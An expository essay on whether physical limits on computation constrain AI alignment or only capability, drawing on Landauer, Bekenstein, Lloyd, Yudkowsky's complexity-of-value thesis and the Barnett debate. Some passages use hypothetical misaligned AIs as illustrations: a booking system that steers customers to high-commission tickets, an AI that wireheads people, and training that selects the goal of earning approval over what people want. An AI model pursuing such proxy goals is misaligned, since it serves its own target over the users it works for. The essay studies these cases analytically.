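# Whether physical limits on computation bound the alignment of AI systems or only their capability

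## The physical limits on computation and the question about alignment

The laws of physics limit how much information a computer of a given size and energy can hold and how fast it can process that information. Physicists worked out the best-known limits between 1961 and 1998. These limits apply to all computers, including those that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to, and people disagree about whether the physical limits on computing also limit alignment.

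One side argues that physical limits bound alignment as well as capability, because every part of alignment involves processing information. People have to express what they want in some finite form, such as written rules or ratings of a system's answers. The system has to store what it learns from them and work out which of its possible actions fit. Somebody then has to check the result. On this view, a finite machine can match human wishes only to a finite precision.

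The other side replies that alignment concerns what a system aims at, not how much it can compute. A thermostat has almost no computing power, yet it keeps a room at the temperature its owner chose, while a far more powerful machine could pursue the wrong goal with great skill. On this view, physical limits on computation restrict how well a machine can achieve its goal but don't affect whether the goal is the right one.

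The two positions contradict each other less than they seem to. The thermostat has the right goal because that goal is a single number. If describing what people want from an advanced AI system took more memory than the system has, no such system could have the right goal, and the reply would fail. If the description took a trillionth of the memory, the physical limit would still exist but would never constrain alignment. The dispute therefore depends on these quantities, and settling it requires actual figures for the physical limits.

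### Capability, alignment and reliability

Capability here means how well a system can achieve goals or complete tasks, whatever the goals are. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what the relevant people want it to pursue. Reliability is how rarely a system departs from its intended behaviour. Engineers usually express it as a failure rate, such as one failure per million requests.

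An AI system that books flights for customers who want the cheapest ticket can fail in different ways. If it overlooks half the airlines, it lacks capability. If it finds the right ticket but a memory chip fault changes the date once in ten thousand bookings, it lacks reliability. If it consistently steers customers to the ticket with the highest commission, it has an alignment problem, which better hardware won't fix. The customer sees a bad booking in every case, so the three problems get confused. An argument that finite hardware must sometimes make mistakes establishes a bound on reliability, and whoever makes it needs a further argument to establish a bound on alignment.

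### Energy, storage and speed

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that a computer gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat for every bit it erases. A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely options, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy), and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

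The laws of physics never merge two different microscopic states into one. When a computer resets a bit to 0 regardless of its earlier value, the information about that value passes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. An AND gate also loses information, because it turns two bits into one. A NOT gate doesn't, because its input can be recovered from its output. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps like this. Landauer's limit therefore applies only to erasing information, and a well-designed machine could in principle avoid most of the heat, although correcting errors means erasing the record of them, which releases some.

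The limit on storage comes from Jacob Bekenstein, who published it in 1981. A sphere of radius R with total energy E can hold at most

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Matter counts towards the energy through E = mc², and putting that in gives about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram-metre, meaning per unit of mass times radius. A human brain has a mass of around 1.5 kilograms and would fit in a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres, so its ceiling is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. That is the information needed to describe the brain down to its last quantum state. It is a very generous ceiling, because hardly any of that detail could serve as usable memory.

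Bekenstein derived his bound by thinking about black holes. If an object held too much entropy (roughly, information about its hidden microscopic state), dropping it into a black hole would reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Other physicists have proposed counterexamples, such as systems with very many kinds of nearly massless particles. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein examines several of these and finds in each a mechanism that preserves the bound, provided that one counts the complete system and that its own gravity is weak.

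Two closely related results limit the speed of computation. Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued in 1962 that a kilogram of matter can process at most c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, bits per second, where h is Planck's constant. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a sharper theorem. A quantum system with average energy E above its lowest energy needs at least a time of πħ/2E to change into a state that a measurement could distinguish from the old one with certainty. If each logical operation needs one such change, the system can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. For one kilogram, counting all its mass as energy, this gives about 5 × 10⁵⁰, four times Bremermann's figure. Running operations in parallel doesn't raise this limit, because splitting the energy among a thousand gates makes each gate a thousand times slower.

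Energy alone does not cap computing speed, although the Margolus–Levitin theorem remains true. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum system that works through any number of logic gates while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. The system's state is spread over a great many steps of the computation at once, so it overlaps heavily with its state a moment before. The machine's speed per unit of energy increases with the number of gates, without limit. A cap on speed requires a further assumption about how densely bits can be packed or how fast signals can travel, as the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) also points out. Physics does restrict both, so some ceiling remains. The figure of 5 × 10⁵⁰ is therefore a sensible indication of scale for a compact machine, but not an exact law.

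### The ultimate laptop and the universe

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), by the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd, is the standard attempt to combine these limits. Lloyd imagined a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that runs as fast and stores as much data as physics permits. It would perform 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

Bekenstein's formula would allow the same object to store around 10⁴² bits, about 10¹¹ times Lloyd's storage figure. Lloyd's figure is lower because he counts the states of what the litre would actually contain, which is radiation at about 600 million degrees. For a machine of this size, ordinary thermodynamics is therefore a much tighter constraint than Bekenstein's bound. Lloyd compares the laptop's memory to a thermonuclear explosion and says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach these limits.

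A less extreme version of the computer keeps its mass as ordinary matter. A kilogram holds about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stores one bit and electromagnetic forces do the switching, Lloyd estimates roughly 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Even this machine would be hard to inspect, because reading out 10²³ of its bits one after another, at a trillion bits per second, would take thousands of years.

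In a second paper, *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd applied the same reasoning to the whole universe. He calculated the maximum number of operations from the energy of all the matter within the cosmic horizon and the time since the big bang, and the maximum number of bits from the entropy that matter would have if it all turned into radiation. The universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits, or on 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can store information too. For comparison, Lloyd's deliberately high estimate for all the computers built by then was around 10³¹ operations.

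### Where current hardware stands

Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a working figure of 10¹² floating-point operations per joule for AI hardware in 2026, or 10⁻¹² joules per operation. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format AI chips use. The figure is lower than manufacturers' advertised peaks because moving data and cooling the building also use energy. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a similar figure, 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, for the rated peak of the NVIDIA H100, an older AI chip. Reilly and Lloyd's *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) gives about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per irreversible logical operation for single transistors.

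| Quantity | Physical limit | Current hardware | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per irreversible bit operation | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 10⁻¹⁶ J (Reilly and Lloyd) | about 4.5 |
| Energy per floating-point operation | at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J if it erases one bit | 10⁻¹² J (Sharma) | at most 8.5 |
| Operations per second in one kilogram | 5 × 10⁵⁰, or 10⁴⁰ in ordinary matter | 5 × 10¹⁶ (one 2026 accelerator chip, counted as a kilogram) | about 34, or 23 |
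| Bits in one kilogram and one litre | 2 × 10³¹ | 1.6 × 10¹³ (a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters) | about 18 |

The two energy rows differ because they measure different operations. One floating-point operation involves a great many bit operations, and Sharma warns that comparing it directly with Landauer's limit is only rough. Together, the rows imply that one floating-point operation uses about as much energy as ten thousand transistor-level operations. The smaller gap better indicates how much energy the switches themselves waste. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range for logic gates of 10³ to 10⁶ times Landauer's limit, consistent with this gap.

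The same paper gives a far more dramatic estimate that AI hardware is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. I'd be inclined to distrust that figure if it weren't easy to see where it comes from.

The figure is the energy used to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), about 1.8 joules, divided by the energy needed to erase between six and sixty bits. Producing a token takes around a trillion floating-point operations, so most of the figure reflects how much computing a token requires, and only a small part reflects waste in the chips.

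Current chip technology will stop becoming more energy-efficient well before it approaches Landauer's limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that CMOS, the standard way of building processors, could reach at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about two hundred times the efficiency of processors at the time. Each operation would still use about 70,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on Landauer's scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware", which seems right.

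Physicists who apply these limits to AI draw conclusions about capability and reliability. Reilly and Lloyd point out that the brain runs on only about 20 watts and that errors accumulate in AI agents that run for a long time, but they make no claim about what such an agent would aim at. These gaps are so wide that anyone who thinks finite resources obstruct alignment in the near future needs to identify something that grows fast enough to cross them. The usual candidates come from mathematics.

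### Physical limits, complexity limits and undecidability

A physical limit is a bound on computation or storage that no engineering can overcome. A complexity limit is a mathematical result on how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. A class of questions is undecidable if no single program can answer all of them correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. Debates about alignment often shift from one of these to another, but building a bigger computer affects each differently. It moves closer to the physical limits, only slightly increases the size of the problems that can be solved under a complexity limit, and has no effect on undecidability.

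Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how their costs grow. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, give the standard definitions of two of them. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input (as its square or cube, for example), and PSPACE contains those for which the memory grows at most polynomially. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Three labels built on these classes come up again and again:

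- A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them.
- A problem is coNP-complete if it is among the hardest of the problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable evidence, such as whether a circuit gives an acceptable output on every input, where one bad input settles the matter.
- A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as everything a computer can solve with polynomial memory, a class that includes working out whether one player can force a win in many kinds of long game.

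Under the standard conjectures, no method solves all cases of any such problem in polynomial time. The obvious method, trying every combination, takes twice as long with each extra yes-or-no variable. A computer a million times faster can handle only twenty more variables in the same time, and the gap of 34 orders of magnitude between a current chip and Lloyd's laptop allows only about 113 more. This growth is why exhaustive testing reaches Bremermann's limit with so few variables, even though the limit is far beyond current hardware. But these results concern the hardest instances of a problem, and the instances people meet in practice may be much easier. A result about growth also does not determine how long any single instance takes to solve.

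The classic undecidable question is whether a given program will ever stop, known as the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer it for all programs. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

Exotic physics does not seem to offer a way round this. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, a computer can run forever and an observer can receive any signal it sends within a finite time. The observer would then know whether the program ever stopped. Borsten and Kim calculate that quantum effects prevent this. An accelerating observer, for instance, meets radiation that gets hotter as the acceleration increases, so the heat the observer can survive limits the speed-up to a finite amount.

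But Turing's proof needs programs with no fixed limit on their memory, and real machines have such a limit. Borsten and Kim note that a computer with finite memory is only a finite automaton, a weaker kind of device, however long it runs. Suppose it has N bits of memory, no randomness and no input from outside. It can be in at most 2ᴺ states, and if it ever returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle forever. So one can find out whether it halts by running it for 2ᴺ steps, because if it hasn't stopped by then, it never will. Input from outside makes the check longer but still possible, because a checker can list the finite set of states that any sequence of inputs could lead to.

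The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. A machine with 400 bits (50 bytes) of memory has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible states, already more than the number of operations Lloyd estimates for the whole history of the universe. There is a method for finding out whether such a machine halts, but nobody can carry it out. That method can take up to 2ᴺ steps for N bits of memory because it assumes nothing about how the machine works. A one-line proof is enough to show that a program that counts down from a thousand halts, even if it has gigabytes of memory.

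The assumption that N is fixed also matters. An AI agent that can rent more storage, or leave notes for itself in files elsewhere, has no fixed N unless the analyst counts all that outside storage as part of the machine. The total is still finite, because the universe has a limited number of bits, but a list of the combined system's possible states would have no practical use.

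## What it means to count human values in bits

Any argument that physics limits alignment has to get from a number of bits to something people want. The usual route has four steps:

1. What people want from an AI system has an information content of V bits.
2. An aligned system must contain a specification (a finite statement, dataset or reward that fixes its objective) of at least V bits.
3. A machine of limited size and energy can hold at most N bits.
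4. If V is greater than N, no such machine can be fully aligned.

Physics supports only step 3. Steps 1 and 2 are claims about values, and "information content" has several meanings that can give very different figures for V.

### Three measures of information

Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to say which of several possible outcomes occurred. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

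H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Suppose half the customers of a flight-booking system want the cheapest ticket, a quarter want the fastest and a quarter want the fewest changes. The entropy of a customer's wish is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one thing by knowing another. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once you know Y. Suppose the booking form asks only whether price matters most. A "yes" leaves no uncertainty, and a "no" leaves two equally likely wishes, which is one bit of uncertainty. Since the two answers are equally likely, the remaining uncertainty averages half a bit, so the form supplies 1 of the original 1.5 bits.

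Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object, and it involves no probabilities. *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the example of a string that repeats one symbol. To print a million zeros, a program needs only a short loop and about 20 bits for the number of repetitions. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant.

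Entropy and shortest program length can differ greatly for the same wishes. Suppose a system has only one customer and already has all fifty pages of that customer's requirements on file. The entropy is zero because there is only one possibility, but the shortest program that states the requirements might be a hundred thousand bits long. If a customer tosses a coin to choose between the cheapest and the fastest ticket, the entropy is one bit, and a program for either rule is very short.

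Mutual information can also be at its maximum when a system does the opposite of what people want. Suppose a system books the most expensive ticket for everyone who wants the cheapest, and the slowest for everyone who wants the fastest. Each booking shows exactly what the customer wanted, so the mutual information between bookings and wishes is as high as it can be.

Step 3 of the argument concerns storage, so it needs V to be a Kolmogorov complexity. Mutual information is the natural measure of how much a machine has learned from people, and entropy measures how much their wishes vary. An argument that estimates V with one of these measures and compares it with a limit on another is missing a step that connects the two.

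### The case that values are complex

The best-known argument that values have high Kolmogorov complexity comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. *Complexity of value* (2016), which Yudkowsky edited, claims that an AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of data for it to do the right thing "without further looking at humans" once its makers have finished it.

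The entry starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These don't seem to reduce to one another. Freedom often makes people happier, for example, but an AI designed only to maximize happiness would do better by mass-producing brains set to maximum happiness than by giving people freedom. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody could encode Frankena's list in a page of Python.

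In a second illustration, a programmer explains "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a convincing simulation. With each correction, the programmer adds a fact that the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

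Factual reasoning, by contrast, may have a simple core, roughly a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. That would explain why brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later discover general relativity. If values have no such core, training an AI on many moral problems gives less assurance that it will get the next one right than similar training on factual problems would.

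Yudkowsky uses a counting argument against the idea that some clever principle could compress the whole list of human values. Most 1,000-byte strings have no short description, and fewer than 1 in 1,024 can shrink to 990 bytes. (The true fraction is far smaller, below one in 10²⁴.) The count is weak evidence about values because it covers all possible strings, nearly all of which are random noise, while human values came from evolution and culture, which usually produce a great deal of structure. Yudkowsky accepts that no general proof rules out every simple proposal. The failures of particular proposals, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure, seem to me better evidence than the count.

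Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. *Complexity of value* mentions a possible program of about 100 states that re-runs evolutionary histories until it finds a species like humanity. The program would be a very short specification of human values, but no physical computer could run it. The entry therefore restricts its thesis to practical methods.

### The extra length once a world model is present

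An AI system that can plan in the human world needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world works and of the concepts people use. The reply to Yudkowsky is that a specification of human values can draw on this model, much as a librarian can fetch the works of Shakespeare, which run to millions of characters, when given only the title. The relevant quantity is then the conditional complexity K(V|W), the length of the shortest program that produces the values V when given the world model W as input.

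The total does not disappear, because

K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V|W) + a small constant.

But the system needs W anyway to be capable. A machine too small to represent friendship can't promote it, so a limit on memory would harm both capability and alignment, because the system would lack knowledge that both require. Alignment adds only K(V|W) to the memory the system needs.

If the concepts in a world model are numbered, a pointer to one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits. Real pointers may need to be longer because they have to distinguish a concept from similar ones. Telecom Paris illustrates this in its account of simplicity theory, which measures complexity relative to what an observer already knows. "A window" is easy to describe, but one particular window is not, because it looks like all the others. Similarly, a world model that contains what people want will also contain what they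 say they want and what makes them press an approval button, and the pointer has to distinguish between these.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes an older MIRI text's claim that a rule for working out human values from evidence could plausibly be much shorter than the values themselves, although every formal proposal for such a rule had failed by 2017.

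A comment under Barnett's post raises a harder problem. Training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the training data, so the desired goal has to be simpler than the other goals that fit. As an invented example, suppose the pointer to what people want takes 40 bits and the pointer to what earns approval takes 30. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a goal, the wrong goal is about a thousand times more likely. If a better world model shortened both pointers by ten bits, the odds would stay the same. A small K(V|W) therefore resolves the worry about memory, but it doesn't show that training will select the right goal.

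### Understanding values and being moved by them

Barnett used language models as evidence that specifying values was easier than MIRI had expected. In 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when their words were ambiguous. Barnett claims that people can ask such a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. This would give them a usable function from outcomes to values, which MIRI had described as hard to produce. The claim is narrower than saying that GPT-4 understands human values, which MIRI had always expected advanced AI to do.

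Barnett says explicitly that this does not show that GPT-4 cares about the answers. Yudkowsky's reply in the comments focuses on that point. He argues that getting a complicated pattern into a system's predictions is straightforward in theory, while getting it into the system's preferences is not. The complexity of values matters because it makes them harder to get into the system's preferences than a single bit would be.

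MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, has a good example of the gap between understanding a purpose and being moved by it. People have learned that natural selection, which shaped them, "intended" sex for reproduction, but they haven't concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent. Similarly, a booking system that steers customers towards high commissions may still be able to identify the cheapest ticket.

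Other commenters argued over whether a short pointer achieves anything. One summed up Barnett's position as code that calls GPT and asks it what is good. Another replied that a program to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers is also short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. The counterargument was that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model inside the system can use the system's own knowledge at every step. That is an advantage only if the rest of the system acts on the model's answers.

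In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett goes further and finds it more plausible that GPT-4's alignment generalizes well, as many other properties of trained models do, than that the model merely understands morality. Sceptics would want evidence from inside the model, or from situations where a hidden goal would lead it to behave badly. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently advanced AI will hold the information about human values, so the two sides agree on the point that matters for the physical argument. They still disagree about which part of the system that information controls, and more memory would not settle that question.

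### Too few bits, or bits about the wrong thing

The discussion under the talk *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 1)* includes the question of whether a shortage of information is a problem for alignment. The speaker's summary described the central challenge as getting enough bits about human values to narrow a search to acceptable solutions.

A commenter objected that bits about human values are everywhere, since people can get them by pointing a camera at almost anything or reading almost anything on the internet. The commenter argued that people lack a way to use this information to make an AI produce one final result rather than another. The speaker answered that getting information and being able to use it are the same problem, because a bit is the ability to cut a set of possibilities in half. If people can't use some data to narrow the search, they don't have information about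 what they are searching for.

The commenter then pointed out that this is not the technical meaning of information. The capacity of a channel (the most information it can carry reliably in each use) limits how much two people can communicate. If they speak different languages, a faster line won't help, because their problem is translation. In the last substantive reply, the speaker moved a long way towards this view, saying that Shannon's formula measures the amount of information but not what the information is about, and that the difficulty is "not so much getting enough bits" as getting bits that are about human values.

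The commenter was right about the definition. A file encrypted with an unbroken cipher can carry full mutual information with the original text and still be useless to anyone without the key. A bit count that falls short can therefore show that a task is impossible, but a sufficient count doesn't show that anyone can do it. *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)* calls the remaining difficulty the pointers problem. The inputs to human values are variables in people's own world models. Someone who cares about a friend's welfare cares about the friend, not about any image or sound a sensor could record. The machine has to find the matching variable in its own model, and the talk's notes call this the most important barrier to alignment.

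In the same thread, someone asked whether the small size of the human genome contradicts Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex. The speaker distinguished values from their generators, the inherited machinery that produces values from a lifetime of experience. The generators could be simple even if the values are complex, and an AI with the same generators and similar experience might arrive at similar values. One critic answered that even genes that act outside the brain matter, since thyroid disorders affect mood and mood affects what people say they value. Another doubted that anyone could separate the generators from culture.

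### Young's theorem about harm

Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, has tried to prove that no specification can ever be complete. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, lets O stand for the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless and I for the system's specification. The theorem is

I(O;I) < H(O).

In words, the specification never contains all the information about harm. In the proof sketch, O contains information missing from I because O lies outside the system. A perfect specification would determine O completely, leaving no information missing, so no specification can be perfect.

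Standard information theory shows only that the mutual information I(O;I) is at most H(O), because I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I) and the remaining uncertainty H(O|I) can't be negative. The data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source, also allows equality. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, derives the strict inequality from data processing together with the "externality" of O. The strictness must therefore come from externality, and the first step of the proof simply assumes that whatever is external contains something the specification lacks.

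A thermostat is a counterexample. If its owner is equally likely to want any of sixteen temperatures, the wish in the owner's head has an entropy of four bits, and a four-bit memory can record it perfectly. The entropy of O is also limited, to at most one bit per situation, because O is a yes-or-no label. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about the territory, but O is only part of the territory.

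Young supports the theorem with semantic entropy, the entropy of the different meanings people attach to a word. Some may take "harm" to mean physical injury, while others include emotional distress or economic damage. Young infers from positive semantic entropy that H(O) is positive, and from that derives the strict inequality. The last step fails for the same reason as before. Positive entropy only means that the answer varies, and the thermostat owner's wish has positive entropy too.

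On one reading, the strict inequality does hold. Let O be the label that a randomly chosen person gives to a case, and suppose people disagree about some cases. A system that sees only the case can't know whose opinion it will have to match, so some uncertainty always remains:

I(O;I) ≤ H(O) − H(O|case) < H(O).

The result is correct, but it does not depend on the machine being finite. A computer with infinite memory would face the same limit, and so would a wise human judge who saw only the case.

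Young proposes measuring alignment by the ratio I(O;I)/H(O), with H(O) estimated from how much people disagree. In the paper's example, people's labels for 1,000 medical triage scenarios have an entropy of 0.8 bits, and a system's predictions capture 0.4 bits. That would show that this system is imperfect, but it wouldn't show that every system must be. The ratio can also be misleading at both extremes. A system that calls every harmful act safe and every safe act harmful scores a perfect 1. And if every scenario divided people 76 to 24 in the same direction, the entropy would be about 0.8 bits, but any system that saw only the scenarios would score zero, even if it always sided with the majority.

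### Whether a specification should reproduce disagreement

That last example raises the question of whether an aligned system has to know how people disagree. Some disagreement is error. If a tired nurse mislabels a triage case, a system that predicted the mistake would have higher mutual information with the labels but would be no better at triage.

In other cases people disagree because the description leaves something out. Young notes that chemotherapy may be harmful in palliative care and beneficial when there is a prospect of a cure. Here the system does need more information, but the missing information is about the patient. Once the description includes it, much of the disagreement should go away.

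Some disagreement remains between people who have the same facts but different values. A system needs only a few bits to record that 76% of people hold one view and 24% another, but it still needs a rule for what to do about the split, such as following the patient's own view or accepting a vote. The talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* warns that averaging or counting votes would lose the context in which people hold their values, since life in a city and life in a large rural family call for different ones. Keeping that context takes more bits than a vote count. But no sensible rule requires the system to predict every individual's verdict, so the entropy of human opinion is a poor estimate of how long a specification must be. Choosing the rule is a political and moral problem, and more computing power wouldn't make the choice more legitimate.

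### Exact and approximate matching

Step 2 of the argument also assumes that a specification has to match values exactly. If any part of what people want is a continuous quantity, an exact match could take infinitely many bits, and every finite machine would fail. But a close approximation can take few bits. Ten bits are enough to specify a number between 0 and 1 to within about a thousandth, and twenty bits to within about a millionth.

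Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon founded, makes this trade-off precise. One chooses a measure of how bad each error is, called the distortion, and asks for the fewest bits that keep the average distortion below some level D:

R(D) = the minimum of I(X;X̂) over all approximations X̂ with average distortion at most D.

Specifying a long series of evenly balanced yes-or-no judgements, where every mistake counts equally, requires 1 − h(D) bits per judgement if a fraction D of them may be wrong. Here h(D) is the entropy of an event with probability D. A million judgements require a million bits if no mistakes are acceptable, about 919,000 if 1% may be wrong, and about 500,000 if 11% may be wrong.

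But mistakes about values may not all matter equally. *Complexity of value* claims that value is fragile, so an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve 0% of the value instead of 95%, if the missing bytes required somebody to be conscious. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind that has every human value except boredom and spends the rest of time replaying one ideal experience. Another mind in the essay enjoys the feeling of making discoveries but never makes any. A shorter wiki entry, also called *Complexity of value*, compares getting most of human value right to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90% like the friend.

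In rate-distortion terms, the claim that human values are fragile is about the distortion measure, which defines how bad each error is. Fragility doesn't imply that the specification must be perfect, because a good code uses its bits to prevent the worst errors. If leaving out consciousness ruins everything, the specification should include consciousness first and use fewer bits on details such as the best colour for a park bench. Even *Value is Fragile* says that only some omissions would be fatal. Phone numbers are also unusually brittle because they have almost no redundancy. Human values may have more, and if several values each rule out the same disaster, losing one does less damage.

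Tolerating some error is risky because rate-distortion theory usually limits the average error, while a powerful optimizer searches for extremes. If a specification gives the wrong score to one plan in a million, and an AI searches a trillion plans for the highest score, about a million of those plans will have wrong scores. If some of those scores are very high, the search will tend to find those plans. A specification that is safe for choosing among ordinary options may therefore be unsafe for such a search. The tolerable error depends on how hard the system optimizes and over what range, which designers can restrict.

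Few people defend exact matching as a requirement. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Yudkowsky asks only for an AI that almost certainly won't kill everyone, and says that the difficulty of alignment does not lie in matching "exact human values". A proof that finite machines can't match human values exactly would not show that this goal is out of reach.

### Writing values down in advance

The other assumption in step 2 is that all V bits must be in the machine before it starts work. Yudkowsky's thesis makes this an explicit condition, since its AI can't observe humans any further. Barnett concludes that the complexity of value mainly shows that an AI must learn values rather than have programmers write them out. MIRI's own agenda makes the same point with image recognition, where people can build a system that learns to recognize cats in photographs even though nobody can write a rule that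 picks them out.

A system can also leave many questions open until they come up. *General alignment plus human values or alignment via human* discusses an AI whose actions will decide which of two new AI designs gets deployed, either of which would take the world into unfamiliar territory. It suggests that the AI act like a good personal assistant, explaining the two possibilities truthfully and asking which to choose. The AI has to know enough about human values to recognize that this choice is worth raising, but it doesn't need a theory of every exotic case. Each yes-or-no answer supplies up to one bit, and most of the questions that a complete specification would cover never arise.

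Learning has an advantage over measurement when people don't know everything they value. A guest on the podcast AXRP (2023) compared explicit measurement to photographing a painting. A photograph copies whatever the camera records more precisely than any other method. But a measured record of human values will lack the unknown aspects, because nobody thought to measure them.

There are serious objections to relying on learning and asking. Some decisions are too fast or too irreversible to wait for an answer, people are sometimes wrong about what they want, and human feedback has other limits. The system also needs the right disposition from the start, because an AI that doesn't care about the answer has no reason to ask an honest question. Rob Bensinger of MIRI made a related point about telling an AI to become friendly once it is clever enough to understand what that means. Somebody has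 to code that instruction too, and nothing in the code specifies what the programmer meant by "friendly". Language models have weakened this objection because they interpret such words well, but a system might still not act on its interpretation.

Indirect specification therefore makes the initial description much shorter, and that description still includes the most important part, the disposition to find out what people want and act on it. The bits the machine acquires later still have to fit in memory, but it never has to store answers to every possible question at once.

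### Whether moral judgement can be codified

Some philosophers hold that no set of principles, however long, could capture good moral judgement. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that if people tried to write down a virtuous person's outlook as rules, cases would keep turning up in which applying the rules mechanically was plainly wrong. He thought a virtuous person sees what a situation calls for, and that others who share enough of that person's concerns can understand the judgement.

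Jonathan Dancy reached a similar conclusion in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), arguing that a fact that favours an action in one situation can be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. One can add an exception for stolen books, but Dancy held that there need not be a finite list of exceptions that covers every case.

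Defenders of principles reply that a reason changes force only when something else in the situation changes, and a sufficiently detailed principle could cover that too. They also ask how people learn to judge new cases if there is no pattern to learn. Particularists such as Dancy answer that people can learn a skill without learning a rule.

Neither philosopher's claim is about finite capacity. McDowell thinks the virtuous person makes these judgements reliably, and a human brain weighs only about 1.5 kilograms. If a bigger rulebook would fail as surely as a small one, the obstacle is not a shortage of memory. A machine also doesn't have to store moral principles to make moral judgements. A neural network that recognizes cats contains no definition of a cat that a person could read, and the same could be true of one that recognizes cruelty.

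A trained network is still a finite program, so it is arguably a kind of code. McDowell could accept that and still deny that the network would judge new cases correctly, because the cases that count as cruel may share no pattern that something without human concerns could detect. Experiments could provide evidence for or against this doubt, which would apply equally to a machine with unlimited storage. In an older essay that Barnett quotes, Yudkowsky points out that a finite message could describe every judgement a person would make, because the brain is not infinitely complicated, though the message might be very long.

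## Whether a finite machine can hold human values

A finite message can still be too long for any machine to store, and by a simple count, human values seem to be such a message. Suppose a situation has 300 features, each present or absent, such as whether anyone is in pain, whether anyone has lied and whether the patient agreed to the treatment. There are then 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a table marking each one acceptable or unacceptable would need one bit per situation. That is about twice Lloyd's estimate of 10⁹⁰ bits for all the matter in the universe. With 400 features, the table would exceed even his higher estimate of 10¹²⁰ bits.

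Smaller machines run out of memory at far fewer features. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters could store a table of 43 features, and Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop could store one of 104. Each extra feature doubles the table, so engineering that increased memory by 18 orders of magnitude would make room for only 61 more features.

A clever program can replace the table for only a small fraction of value functions, where a value function is any rule that gives a verdict on every situation. A memory of N bits can represent at most 2ᴺ different value functions. With 300 features there are 2 to the power 2 × 10⁹⁰ value functions. A memory the size of the universe could represent about one in every 2 to the power 10⁹⁰ of them, so almost all are too complex for any machine that could exist to represent.

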